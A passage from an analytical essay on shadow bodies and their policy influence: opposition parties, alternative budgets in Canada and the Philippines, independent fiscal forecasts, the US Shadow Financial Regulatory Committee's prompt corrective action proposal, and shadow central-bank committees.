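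The study meets part of the attribution test. An amendment is a precise demand with a date, so it is easy to complete the first two steps, establishing what the group asked for and when. It is harder to establish who else asked for the same change. In *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, Russell (2015) counted 117 substantive government amendments that responded to pressure in Parliament, and traced at least 50 of them partly to select committees, the cross-party groups that examine departments. Pressure groups often contributed to amendments too, and in *Legislation at Westminster*, Russell and Gover (2017) concluded that nobody can separate their influence from Parliament's. Ministers might also have spotted some of the flaws themselves.

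But the count also misses influence, because ministers often change a bill before publishing it when they expect trouble, and those changes never appear as amendments. In the Scottish Parliament between 1999 and 2003, ministers similarly seemed to dominate until Shephard and Cairney looked at who had first proposed each change.

### The windfall tax, school meals and the circuit breaker

An opposition tries to influence more than bills. In January 2022 Labour began calling for a windfall tax, a one-off charge on the unusually high profits of oil and gas companies. Ministers rejected the idea for months. In February Boris Johnson called it "totally ridiculous", one of several such remarks that The Independent later collected. On 26 May his chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced a 25% tax on those profits (Walsh, Sen and Fankhauser, 2022, *Implications of the Energy Profits Levy for long-term UK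 Energy Strategy*). According to BBC News' *Cost of living*, he expected it to raise £5 billion over the following year.

Labour has a good case here, because it made a specific demand while the government was publicly committed to the opposite. Conservative MPs had voted down an amendment by Labour's Ed Miliband to force a windfall tax a week before the announcement, according to The London Economic. But other opposition parties, campaigners and experts also wanted the tax, according to the Big Issue's *What is the windfall tax on energy companies in the UK?*.

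Events were also pushing ministers towards a windfall tax. edie's *Rishi Sunak announces £5bn windfall tax on fossil fuel giants* reported that Shell's quarterly profit had tripled in a year to a record $9.13 billion. The head of BP said a windfall tax would not hinder his company's investment plans, which undercut a main objection to it. Sunak said the economic picture had worsened. With profits and household bills both rising so fast, some such tax was likely before long, and Labour's campaign probably brought it forward.

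Nobody can say how much the opposition influenced the tax. The last step of the attribution test is a comparison with somewhere that lacks the shadow body, which is almost impossible because every parliamentary democracy has an opposition. Sunak did shape the tax himself, adding an 80% allowance for new investment and an end date of December 2025, according to the Institute for Government. He also avoided the words "windfall tax" and called it an energy profits levy, which fits governments' habit of denying the opposition a clear victory.

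Labour had a weaker claim to credit in October 2020, when the footballer Marcus Rashford was campaigning for poorer children to get free meals during the half-term holiday. Labour used one of its opposition days to force a vote. The government won the vote and later gave way. Rashford's campaign came first and is the more likely cause, though the Institute for Government notes that the motion allowed Labour to keep public attention on the issue. The motion also put MPs' votes against the meals on the record.

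That same month Starmer called for a "circuit breaker", the day after Johnson had announced a milder system of local restrictions. On 31 October Johnson phoned him to say that a national lockdown was coming. Starmer was repeating SAGE's advice, which ministers had already turned down, so this was less of a success for Labour than the dates alone suggest. Repeating the advice was useful for an opposition to do, but it can't have been what made the lockdown necessary.

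### Bank of England independence and the Office for Budget Responsibility

Shadow ministers have far more effect when their party wins the election. Until 1997 Britain's chancellor set interest rates. In 1992 Ed Balls, a young economist, argued for an independent central bank in a pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank. The New Statesman (2022) credits the pamphlet with convincing Gordon Brown. Balls went to work for Brown, who became shadow chancellor. By his own account, Balls met the Treasury's top official, Terry Burns, once or twice a week for hours at a time in the year before the 1997 election.

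Labour won on 1 May. Balls (2001) recalled in *2001 Speech at the Oxford Business Alumni Annual Lecture* that Brown told Burns what he intended and handed him a draft letter at their first meeting after the election. Brown announced the change on 6 May, which the San Francisco Fed, part of the US central bank, ranks among the most important dates in the Bank's history.

This is a case of entry into office, and it does well on the attribution test. The idea wasn't Labour's alone, since the Liberal Democrats had proposed Bank of England independence in their 1992 manifesto. But the Conservatives said it would damage the country's future and opposed it until 2000, so it would not have come in May 1997 if they had won. Without the draft letter, it would probably not have come within a week of Labour's victory. Brown also had political reasons. *Gordon Unbound* (2012) argues that he took a contentious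 issue out of party politics to signal competence and impose discipline on his own side.

On 29 September 2008 George Osborne, then the Conservative shadow chancellor, proposed an Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to judge publicly whether governments were keeping to their own budget targets. Public Finance's *Economists cast doubt on Tory Budget regulator plan* (2008) traced the idea to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute known for its independent budget forecasts. The Russell Group's *Creation of the Office for Budget Responsibility* says that work at the University of Glasgow underpinned the party's policy paper. The Glasgow researchers also presented their findings to the offices of the Labour chancellor and prime minister in 2008 and 2009. The OBR was created only after the change of government, which suggests that the party in power mattered as well as the idea.

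Osborne set up a shadow version of the Office for Budget Responsibility while he was still in opposition. BBC News' *Tories launch budget 'watchdog'* describes a body under Alan Budd, a former Treasury adviser, which was to have forecasts ready for an emergency budget within 50 days of an election victory. The shadow office had existed for some months when Osborne became chancellor in May 2010. He created the official one that month, with Budd in charge of a committee of three, as MPA's *Chancellor creates Independent Office for Budget Responsibility* reported.

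The head start gave the OBR speed but not much credibility. A post on the university blog Policy@Manchester (2010) asked whether the office would depend on the Treasury's own analysis and said it looked "more like a gimmick than a serious reform". Budd's departure after three months made matters worse. *Off Budd (Office for Budget Responsibility)* (Talbot, 2010) suggested it might fatally wound the reform. Budd and his two colleagues had recognised part of the problem. In July, their *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility* (Budd, Dicks and Parker, 2010) recommended moving the office out of the Treasury building, transferring analysts to it and giving Parliament a role in appointments. The bill that put the OBR into law was one of the 12 that Russell and colleagues studied.

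Both shadow chancellors planned to give independent experts some of the chancellor's responsibilities. A party that has been out of power for years can't point to recent results, so it has good reason to accept the judgment of people voters may trust more. Osborne told his party conference that the office would "hold us to our promises".

### Too few staff, too much politics

Critics say shadow ministers know too little and care too much about winning. Even with several million pounds a year, an opposition has "few policy experts to rival the civil service" (Russell and Gover) and relies on pressure groups to compensate. The Parliament of Australia's *The (official) Opposition* similarly notes that the opposition leader there "gets no help from permanent officials". Prasser (2017), also writing about Australia, argues that criticism is easy and that oppositions rarely uncover failings themselves,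 instead following the media, auditors and sometimes the government. The British retreats of 2020 and 2022 partly support his argument, since much of the pressure came from Rashford, SAGE and the oil companies' results.

Neil Kinnock, who led Labour in opposition for almost nine years, said that "the only test of a good opposition is to stop being in opposition". A shadow minister with that aim may attack a sensible policy because it is unpopular. An expert panel has less to gain from doing so, though the Pollock dispute showed that experts also protect their influence.

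The usual reply is that voters can hold a shadow cabinet to account. A shadow chancellor who makes an unworkable promise may have to explain its failure as chancellor a year later, whereas voters could not remove the members of Independent SAGE. Fear of losing votes also discourages an opposition from simply obstructing Parliament.

The reply is partly right, but voters choose between whole parties and can't reward or punish a single policy. They also have to know about a policy to judge it. Labour's 1997 manifesto promised to reform the Bank of England so that decisions would be "free from short-term political manipulation", and Balls saw independence as keeping that promise. The campaign group Positive Money (2022) objects that independence itself was not in the manifesto, and calls it arguably the biggest change to UK economic policy "that no one voted for". Voters could first judge it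 at the 2001 general election, and by then even the Conservatives had stopped opposing it.

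## Alternative budgets and outside fiscal forecasts

A shadow chancellor can attack a budget without writing another one, but an alternative budget must include a full set of tax and spending plans, with a cost for each, that balances by the same rules as the official budget. If it proposes more money for hospitals, it must name the tax that will pay for it or show the extra borrowing.

An outside fiscal forecast is narrower than an alternative budget. The forecasters take the government's plans as they are and estimate how much it will collect, spend and borrow. Anyone writing an alternative budget also needs such a forecast, to know how much money there is to spend. Forecasts are easier to judge because people can eventually check them against the public accounts, while nobody can observe what a tax that never became law would have raised.

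### How one assumption changes a deficit

Suppose a country has an economy worth 2,000 billion a year, and its government collects 20% of that in tax and plans to spend 425 billion next year. If the economy grows by 5% in cash terms (real growth plus inflation), it reaches 2,100 billion, tax brings in 420 billion and the deficit is 5 billion. If it grows by 4%, it reaches 2,080 billion, tax brings in 416 billion and the deficit is 9 billion. Lowering growth by one percentage point nearly doubles the deficit, even with no change in tax or spending policy. If growth stays a point lower for four years, revenue in the fourth year is about 18 billion lower.

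A finance ministry can get the same result less visibly. It can keep the 5% growth and assume that tax will bring in 19.8% of the economy instead of 20%, which gives a deficit of 9.2 billion. Outsiders would soon notice an odd growth figure, because banks and institutes publish their own growth forecasts, but few people would notice the lower tax share.

### Canada's alternative budget and the surprise surpluses

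In *Alternative Federal Budget*, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA), a left-leaning research institute in Ottawa, describes its project of that name as a "what if" exercise. The CCPA has coordinated the project since 1994 and published the first edition in 1995. CHO!CES, a social justice group in Winnipeg, had already tried the idea on Manitoba's provincial and municipal budgets, as Dumaine recounts in *The Alternative Federal Budget*. By 1998 more than 50 unions and community groups were sponsoring the federal version.

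That year the coalition released its budget two weeks before Paul Martin, the Liberal finance minister, released his. Jim Stanford, an economist with the Canadian Auto Workers union who helped lead the project's forecasting, compared the two in *Paul Martin Versus the Alternative* (1998). The alternative budget had $118.7 billion of programme spending against Martin's $104.5 billion (all sums in Canadian dollars), but still balanced. It assumed the economy would grow 6.0% in cash terms, while Martin assumed 4.1%. Stanford argued that lower interest rates, restored programmes and a little more inflation would produce the faster growth.

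Only a small part of the money for the programmes came from the growth assumption. The alternative budget had $9.2 billion more revenue than Martin's, and roughly $8 billion of that came from assuming that the government would collect 17.8% of the economy instead of 16.9%. Nobody can check whether growth would have reached 6%, because no government tried the policies.

Stanford's forecast for Martin's own budget is easier to test. Martin presented a balanced budget with a $3 billion reserve, and Stanford predicted a surplus of $8 billion to $10 billion. The recorded surplus was $3.1 billion, but programme spending ended the year $6.9 billion above plan, according to figures that Stanford later compiled in the Alternative Federal Budget's *Paul Martin, the Deficit, and the Debt* (2003). With spending on plan, the surplus would have been $10 billion. Stanford noted that the government often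 announced new spending just before the year closed, which used up money it had not forecast.

| Fiscal years | Official target | Alternative forecast | Recorded surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998/99 | $3.0bn | $8bn to $10bn | $3.1bn |
| 1999/2000 to 2001/02 | $7.5bn | $40bn | $39.7bn |
| 2002/03 and 2003/04 | $6.0bn | $27.9bn | $16.1bn |

The official targets count the reserve as a surplus. The CCPA advertised the forecast in the middle row, which was very accurate, in *Forecasting record far better than government's*. The same press release contained the forecast in the last row, which was $11.8 billion too high. That forecast assumed no new taxes or spending, and programme spending rose by about $8 billion in the second year, so ministers' later decisions may explain much of the error. Something similar happened in 2004/05. In July 2005, after that fiscal year had ended, Ellen Russell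 (2005) still forecast a surplus of $6.8 billion for it in *Federal Fiscal Forecasting Round 3*. The government had spent about $9 billion at the end of the year and reported a surplus of $1.6 billion, according to a Conservative platform quoted by the blog Support the OPBO (2009). The CCPA's economists estimated how much money would be available better than they predicted how ministers would use it.

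The finance department beat its budget target in each of the ten years to 2003/04, by an average of $8.5 billion. In 1997/98, for example, it planned a deficit of $17 billion and ended with a surplus of $3.8 billion. Stanford explained the gap to MPs in February 2005 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance, *Evidence*, 2005). Growth had been stronger and interest rates slightly lower than forecasters expected, but by the department's own rules of thumb that was worth only about $2 billion a year. The other $6 billion or so came from the next step, the 19.8% in the invented example, where officials use the growth forecast to estimate revenue and spending.

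Martin was cautious because finance officials under the previous Conservative government had repeatedly underestimated deficits, and he wanted to restore the department's credibility. Jeffrey notes in *The Parliamentary Budget Officer Two Years Later* that many economists defended the surprise surpluses as the normal result of prudent budgeting. Stanford accepted that this argument might have been justified in 1995, but thought the gloomy figures had since served to discourage demands for public spending. He also ran a simulation in which Martin froze programme spending at its 1994 level instead of cutting it, and the budget still balanced by 1999. The simulation assumes that the government would have paid the same interest rate either way. If the cuts helped to lower Canada's rates, the simulation makes the freeze look better than it would have been.

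### Did the gap lead to the Parliamentary Budget Officer?

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) gives MPs independent analysis of public finances and the cost of proposals. The PBO's *History* traces the post, which Parliament created in December 2006, to criticism of the government's forecasts. The CCPA had been making that criticism for years, and in 2008 one of its economists told MPs that the CCPA had been the first in Canada to do so, according to openparliament.ca.

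The idea for the office was older than the CCPA's alternative budget, so we can't conclude that the CCPA brought the office about. In 1994 the consultants Ernst & Young recommended an independent forecasting agency, but the government ignored them, as Levy recounts in *A Parliamentary Budget Officer for Canada*. Stephen Harper, then the Conservative leader of the opposition, revived the idea. On 6 October 2004 he complained in the Commons that recent budgets had understated surpluses by an average of $6.5 billion a year. Wherry's *Where does the Parliamentary Budget Officer go from here?* reports that Harper asked for an office like the US Congressional Budget Office.

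The Commons finance committee then hired four outside forecasters, including the CCPA, to advise MPs on the budget. This was the closest Canada came to testing the idea before it had a budget officer. The committee hired them after Harper made his proposal, so their work can't have caused it. *CCPA report to HOC finance committee predicts large surpluses ahead*, which called for a permanent independent body, came later still.

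Tim O'Neill, a former bank economist whom Martin had asked to review the forecasts, blamed their bias on the government's rule that it must never run a deficit. He doubted that hiring outside economists would solve the problem, because officials who couldn't risk a deficit would always leave themselves a margin. Russell answered that if the rule biased the department, MPs needed figures from people who weren't bound by it.

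Harper won the 2006 election and put the budget officer into his government's first bill. The office would probably have been created at about the same time without the CCPA, because anyone could see the gap between budgets and outcomes in the public accounts, and a scandal over government sponsorship contracts had made accountability popular. The CCPA identified the problem early and then showed a parliamentary committee that outsiders could do the work. The Conservatives and the CCPA wanted to use the surpluses quite differently, so their agreement that the figures were wrong was more persuasive than either side's complaint alone.

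The parliamentary librarian, who oversaw the new office, told MPs that it should not produce a rival forecast. Kevin Page, the first budget officer, produced one anyway. His office received $1.9 million for 2009/10 instead of the promised $2.8 million.

Canadians still turn to unofficial forecasts when official ones are late. In July 2025, with no federal budget due until the autumn, the C.D. Howe Institute's *No Budget, No Plan* (2025) projected deficits averaging $77.7 billion over four years. In October, three of its economists criticized the PBO's lower projection of $68.5 billion in *Beware the False Comfort in PBO Deficit Projections* (Drummond, Laurin and Robson, 2025). The government's budget that autumn forecast $78.3 billion for 2025/26, which seemed to support their criticism. By April 2026 the estimate had fallen to $66.9 billion, closer to the PBO's projection, according to the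 National Post's *Read the full text of Canada's 2026 spring economic update* (2026). The CCPA published its latest alternative budget, *Alternative federal budget 2026-27* (2026), in September.

### The Philippines: working through legislators

In the Philippines, the idea of an alternative budget came partly from a congressman named Cayetano. Briones (2010) recalled that in early June 2006 he suggested citizens' groups and legislators push for one together. Leonor Briones, a former national treasurer, was the lead convenor of Social Watch Philippines, a network that had campaigned for development funding for six years. She thought groups should propose budgets as well as analyse them.

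The Alternative Budget Initiative works inside the official process. Member groups form clusters for education, health, agriculture and the environment. Each cluster consults government departments and friendly legislators and drafts proposals for higher spending, which the legislators then take into the budget debate. For the 2008 budget, 48 groups took part. Social Watch Philippines described that round as essentially an initiative of the minority bloc in the House of Representatives, though open to others. The initiative proposes additions in a few fields rather than a complete budget like the CCPA's, so it doesn't have to settle every trade-off in the national accounts.

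Congress added 5.3 billion pesos to the 2007 budget in line with the initiative's proposals, and 6.3 billion the following year. Neither Independent SAGE nor the CCPA had its proposals adopted on this scale. *Alternative Budget Initiative* (2013), the UNDP's summary of a study of the first three years, describes the lobbying as successful.

It is less clear how much credit the groups deserve. Without them, opposition legislators would still have asked for some extra money for schools and clinics. A minority bloc can't pass a budget alone, so members of the majority must have wanted the additions or accepted them as part of a bargain. The best evidence of the groups' influence is that their proposals named particular programmes and sums. A fairer test would compare their four fields with others that had no cluster of campaigners over the same years.

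The totals also don't measure spending. An appropriation permits a government to spend, but in the Philippines the president has had wide control over how the money is then used. In December 2008, Briones complained that one person controlled most public funds through special purpose funds, unprogrammed funds and the use of savings, according to the Philippine Star's *Government urged to hike budget for agri, environment, health, education* (2008). If so, a president could accept the initiative's additions in Congress and later withhold the money. The 5.3 billion and 6.3 billion are therefore best read as upper limits on what the additions delivered.

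The groups seem to have drawn the same conclusion, because they began to campaign about who controlled the money as well as how much there was. In 2015 they objected to lump sums in the proposed 3 trillion peso budget for 2016, which had no detailed list of projects and so left officials to choose them later (BusinessMirror, *Budget watchdog alarmed by lump-sum appropriations in P3-T 2016 national budget*, 2015). By 2016 the initiative had grown to about 160 organisations and individuals and was publishing its proposals each year as the "Orange Book", according to Social Watch's *Alternative Budget Initiative in the Philippines* (2016). Social Watch Philippines still produces costed proposals, and a recent set asked for 28 billion pesos for alternative schooling, special needs education and related programmes (Daily Guardian, *Budget watchdog seeks full funding for health, education*).

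### The UK's missing forecast in September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the UK's new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced the largest tax cuts in decades without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, which the Conservatives had first proposed while in opposition. The OBR's last forecast dated from March, before energy prices and interest rates rose much further.

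A few days before Kwarteng spoke, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) called the lack of an official forecast "disappointing" in *Fiscal targets legislated only in January would be missed* (2022), and published its own. *Reversing NICs and corporation tax rises would leave debt on an unsustainable path* (Emmerson and Stockton, 2022) used economic forecasts from the bank Citi. After the speech, the IFS updated the figures, which Stockton (2022) presented in *Gambling on growth*.

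| Government borrowing, £bn | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR, March 2022 | 99 | 50 | 37 | 35 | 32 |
| IFS and Citi, September 2022 | 231 | 162 | 102 | 96 | 104 |

Much of the increase in borrowing in the first two years came from the government's temporary support for energy bills. The later years were more worrying, because borrowing stayed more than £60 billion a year above the March forecast after that support ended, and tax cuts accounted for about half of the difference. In October the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Outlook for the public finances* (2022) forecast borrowing of £103 billion in 2026–27 and attributed £43 billion of the increase directly to the permanent tax cuts. McSherry's *UK needs £62bn cuts or tax rises to tame debt* (2022) reported that Kwarteng would have needed £62 billion of tax rises or spending cuts to stop debt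 growing as a share of the economy.

Higher inflation raised spending on benefits and debt interest, and the tax cuts lowered revenue. Slower growth could not explain the change, because Citi expected higher inflation as well as weaker real growth than the OBR had in March, so the cash size of the economy was much closer to the March forecast.

Other outside groups also published assessments in the absence of an official forecast. The Tony Blair Institute published *All Pain, Little Gain* (2022) on 29 September. A day later, the consultancy Cebr was more optimistic. Its *Public borrowing may be less out of control than the markets think* (2022) argued that the package was closer to fiscal responsibility than investors assumed, and that the government had made trouble for itself by not publishing a full costing. An official forecast would have given investors a common starting point, though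 it would not have ended such disagreements.

The pound and the price of government bonds had already fallen sharply. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, dropped most of the tax cuts. The IFS was right about the direction of the public finances, but it probably didn't cause the reversal. Investors began selling as Kwarteng spoke, and large banks had their own forecasters, including the economists at Citi whose work the IFS was using. The IFS's figures mattered more to people without forecasters, such as MPs and journalists, who could compare the chancellor's claims with a public estimate. For a few weeks, the IFS partly filled in for the OBR.

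The Labour government that took office in July 2024 extended the rules on fiscal forecasts. Chancellors already had to commission two a year, one of them for the Budget, but the rules did not cover every large announcement in between. The *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, which took effect that October, requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for an assessment before a minister announces "fiscally significant" measures to the Commons. These are measures that cost at least 1% of national income, about £30 billion, in any year of the forecast. According to RegFollower, temporary emergency measures are exempt if they will end within two years. Kwarteng's permanent tax cuts would have crossed the threshold, while his government's energy support might have qualified for the exemption.

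The Treasury presented the law as a guarantee that no government could sideline the OBR again, in a press release that RegRadar reposted as *Charter for Budget Responsibility approved by Parliament*. The law gave the IFS no formal role. Labour acted because of the events of 2022, and the fall in the markets would have been reason enough even without the IFS's forecast.

### Values, models and track records

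The CCPA never hid its politics. Stanford gave Martin's 1998 budget a D+ and accused him of "quite simply lying" about the money available for public services. In Pielke's terms, that makes the group an open issue advocate. But it kept its politics out of the growth forecast by using other forecasters' figures. For its 2005 report to MPs, it took the median of ten published forecasts and applied its own estimates of revenue and spending. Readers who disliked its spending plans could still use the forecast. In 2008 it also told MPs that its predicted surplus would become a deficit if growth fell below 2.65% in cash terms. MPs trusted the method enough to hire the CCPA alongside the Conference Board of Canada, a mainstream research organisation.

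The IFS had less of a political position to disclose, since it was testing a government's plans and had no rival budget to promote. It named the funders of its reports, the Nuffield Foundation and Citi. That disclosure mattered because a bank has a financial interest in how investors see public debt. Paul Johnson, the institute's director, also warned that its borrowing forecast could be wrong "by tens of billions in either direction" (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2022). The warning made the forecast harder to dismiss later, though it would also have excused a large error.

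The Philippine initiative relied instead on Briones's experience running the national treasury and on its large number of member groups. The many groups made it hard to call the proposals one faction's wish list, although the initiative's close link with the House minority invited that charge. The initiative makes no forecasts that can be checked against the accounts. An equivalent test would be an annual list of each addition that Congress accepted, showing how much the government released and how much departments spent.

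Track records are more convincing when the forecaster doesn't pick which years to count. The CCPA chose the three years in which its forecast was almost exact. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2021) compared its projections with the finance department's and published the results even though the department's fiscal projections were generally less biased and more accurate. The two did equally well on the economy.

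## Economists' shadow committees on banking and interest rates

Economists have also set up committees to shadow bank regulators and central banks. Like the groups that publish alternative budgets, these committees put numbers on their advice, and some did so at every meeting for years. The US Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee has a better claim to have changed a law than Independent SAGE or the CCPA.

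The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee met from 1986 to 2015. It began with five banking professors who had worked together on a task force for the American Bankers Association, and they added other academics, bank lawyers and a banker. According to *Financial Crises and Policy Responses* (Litan, 2016), a history by a former co-chair, they met in Washington four times a year. They argued all day on the Sunday, usually after hearing a guest, most often a serving official who spoke off the record, and released their statements at a press lunch on the Monday. Charitable foundations and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, funded the committee. Its public list of statements (Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, 2023) has 362 numbered items, so anyone can check what it asked for.

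### Acting before a bank runs out of capital

A bank's capital is what it would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. In the 1980s hundreds of American savings and loans, which specialised in mortgages, had negative capital. Regulators let many of them stay open and hoped they would recover. Litan estimates that dealing with the insolvent ones in 1986 might have cost as little as $15 billion. By 1989 the cost had passed $100 billion.

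Insolvent lenders had good reason to gamble, because the owners would keep any winnings and the government's deposit insurance fund would bear the losses. Depositors had no reason to leave, since the government insured their money. Regulators had reason to delay closing these lenders, because their insurance fund could not afford it and asking taxpayers for money would have enlarged the federal deficit.

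Two members of the committee, George Benston and George Kaufman, published a remedy in 1988 called structured early intervention and resolution. Benston and Kaufman (1997) later explained in *FDICIA After Five Years* that regulators would treat a weakening bank much as banks treat their own borrowers, with conditions that tighten as its capital falls below levels fixed in advance. A bank with capital of at least 10% of its assets would face little supervision. Below 10%, regulators could restrict its growth and dividends. Below 6%, they would have to impose sanctions. Below 3%, they would have to sell, merge or close it quickly, while it could still repay its depositors. Banks would report capital at market values so they couldn't hide losses by using old prices. The full committee endorsed the idea in December 1988.

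### The 1991 law

A version of the proposal failed in the Senate in 1990. Congress passed another at the end of 1991, in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA), under the name "prompt corrective action". The law sorts banks into five categories. Two of the measures count safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value ("risk-weighted"). Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money, while total capital also includes some kinds of long-term debt. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the thresholds that applied in the 2008 crisis:

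| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 4% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less | | |

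A bank has to pass all three tests to stay in the top two categories.

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of assets and $930 million of debts, mostly deposits. Its capital is $70 million, or 7% of assets, so it is well capitalised (assuming the risk-weighted measures agree). A $25 million loss on property loans cuts its capital to $45 million, or 4.6% of its remaining assets. The bank is now only adequately capitalised, and regulators can limit the deposits it takes through brokers. Another $10 million of losses cuts the ratio to 3.6%. The bank is now undercapitalised, must submit a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth and dividends. Another $10 million of losses cuts the ratio to 2.6%, and regulators can have the bank's managers dismissed. A further $8 million cuts it to 1.8%, and regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank. Under Benston and Kaufman's original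 numbers, sanctions would have become compulsory at 4.6%, and regulators would have had to sell, merge or close the bank at 2.6%.

When the bank closes, its assets are worth $947 million on paper, $17 million more than its debts, so nobody should lose money. If those assets were really worth 5% less, they would fetch about $900 million against debts of $930 million, and the insurance fund would have to cover most of the gap.

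### How much credit does the committee deserve?

The proposal does well on the first two steps of the attribution test because it contained exact numbers and the committee backed it more than two years before the Treasury recommended capital "zones" in February 1991. Litan says nobody can show which of the committee's ideas reached policy, but he treats this one as a clear exception. Much of the case comes from people with a stake in it, since Litan is a former co-chair and Benston and Kaufman were describing what happened to their own idea.

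Others were pressing for something similar. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards, and found that in about half the cases supervision had neither raised their capital nor fixed the underlying causes. It also recommended compulsory "tripwires", according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the three main bank regulators. Litan credits Richard Carnell, a Senate aide, with persuading senators to put the rule into the law. By 1991 so many banks had failed that the deposit insurance fund was insolvent on ordinary insurance accounting, so Congress would have passed some kind of banking reform that year even without a shadow committee.

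The committee's rivals favored other reforms, including private deposit insurance, lower insurance limits and "narrow" banks that could hold only very safe assets. Those would have upset depositors or changed how banks worked. Early intervention left deposit insurance and ordinary banking in place, and Benston and Kaufman think politicians liked it for that reason, though it was not most academics' first choice. Without the two economists, Congress would probably still have limited regulators' discretion, but the ladder of capital levels might have looked quite different. It is harder to say how much the committee added to its two members' own paper, but it gave the idea a regular platform in Washington, with officials in the room.

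Regulators were the bill's strongest opponents, and they succeeded in weakening it. Congress gave them longer to close failing banks. It also cut the Federal Reserve's penalty for lending to banks that later failed, from a share of the loss to a little lost interest. The law fixed only the 2% capital threshold and left regulators to choose the others. They set these so low that almost every bank was at least adequately capitalised from the start, and they judged market-value accounting impractical. An FDIC symposium volume, *History of the Eighties*, found that supervisors in the 1980s had usually restricted troubled banks before the new rule would have required it.

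### The rule in the 2008 crisis

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the rule was little used. More than 300 then failed by the end of 2010, costing the insurance fund an estimated total of almost $60 billion. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the fund, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever being undercapitalised on paper, with a median loss of 29.1%. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO found that the rule might have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the effect was too small to rule out chance.

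That comparison leaves out banks that stayed out of trouble because the rule existed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to avoid triggering it. The inspectors general found that regulators had generally applied the rule as Congress intended and had closed the worst banks promptly, so it curbed the leniency of the 1980s. But of the 489 banks that fell below the minimum between January 2006 and March 2010, 291 had failed by the end of 2010. Capital is a late warning because it usually falls only after loans have gone bad and managers have made mistakes.

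In 1997, Benston and Kaufman blamed regulators for not raising the thresholds or moving towards market values, though the law allowed both. Judging by the imaginary bank, higher thresholds would probably have given regulators some more time. The case for market values is weaker, and Litan himself disagrees with the committee about them. Most bank loans have no market price, and in a panic the prices that do exist can make a sound bank look insolvent.

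In hindsight, GAO's 1991 proposal looks better than the committee's on this point. Its first tripwire would have triggered action when a bank's practices became unsafe, before its capital fell. Congress did order standards for management and loan quality, but in 1994 it dropped the requirement that the ones for loan quality and earnings be numerical, and regulators rarely used the standards. In 2011 GAO again recommended considering more triggers, after finding that bad loans, weak earnings, scarce liquid assets and concentrated lending all gave early warning of failure.

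The rule did even less about the largest banks. In October 2008 the government put capital into nine of them instead of letting any fail. The same weakness reappeared in 2023, when Silvergate, SVB and Signature were all "well" capitalised until just before they collapsed, according to the consultancy FedFin (2023). That July FER (2023), a roundtable of financial economists, again asked for better incentives for prompt intervention.

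### Shadowing interest rates

The banking committee took its format from the Shadow Open Market Committee, which first met in September 1973, when US inflation was rising fast. Its founders, including Karl Brunner, Allan Meltzer and Anna Schwartz, were monetarists, who blamed inflation on excessive growth in the money supply. The committee saw itself as an "outside watchdog" of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bordo and Levy (2024), in *The 50 Year History of the SOMC and the Evolution of Monetary Policy*, credit it with influencing the debate in Congress and the Federal Reserve about how to reduce inflation.

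That influence is hard to test, because the committee met only twice a year and its main purpose was not to recommend a particular interest rate. In a later simulation, the committee's advice produced lower inflation and smaller losses of output than the Fed's actual policy. This result supports the advice but doesn't show whether the advice influenced the Fed.

The committees that shadow European central banks are easier to check because they answer the same question as the officials, a few days earlier. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, set one up for the Bank of England in July 1997, soon after the Bank gained independence. Nine of its pool of 14 economists vote at each meeting, the same number as on the official committee, and it publishes their votes. The German newspaper Handelsblatt has run one for the European Central Bank (ECB) since 2002. Its 15 economists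 usually confer by telephone, and a journalist chairs without voting.

*What's in a Second Opinion?* (Neuenkirch and Siklos, 2013) compared both with the official decisions, from 2002 for Britain and 2006 for the euro area, up to December 2012.

| | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions compared | 103 | 74 |
| Shadow committee disagreed | 19 | 22 |
| Shadow wanted a higher rate | 16 | 1 |
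| Shadow wanted a lower rate | 3 | 21 |

The gaps were typically a quarter of a percentage point. The high rate of agreement is less impressive than it looks, and less informative than the direction of the disagreements, because each shadow committee starts from the rate the central bank last set, even one it opposed.

To find out what lay behind them, Neuenkirch and Siklos fitted a Taylor rule to each committee. This is an equation that describes how a committee sets rates, and in simplified form theirs was:

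rate = ρ × previous official rate + (1 − ρ) × (c × real interest rate + a × inflation gap + b × growth gap)

*a* measures how strongly a committee reacts to the inflation gap, which is forecast inflation minus the target, and *b* measures how strongly it reacts to the growth gap, which is forecast growth minus a normal 1.5%. From 2002 to 2008, the British shadow committee reacted more strongly to inflation than the Bank of England did (*a* was 5.2 against 4.2) and less strongly to growth (*b* was 4.6 against 5.9). Before the ECB paused its rate changes in 2009, its shadow committee reacted more strongly to growth than the ECB did (*b* was 4.1 against 2.5).

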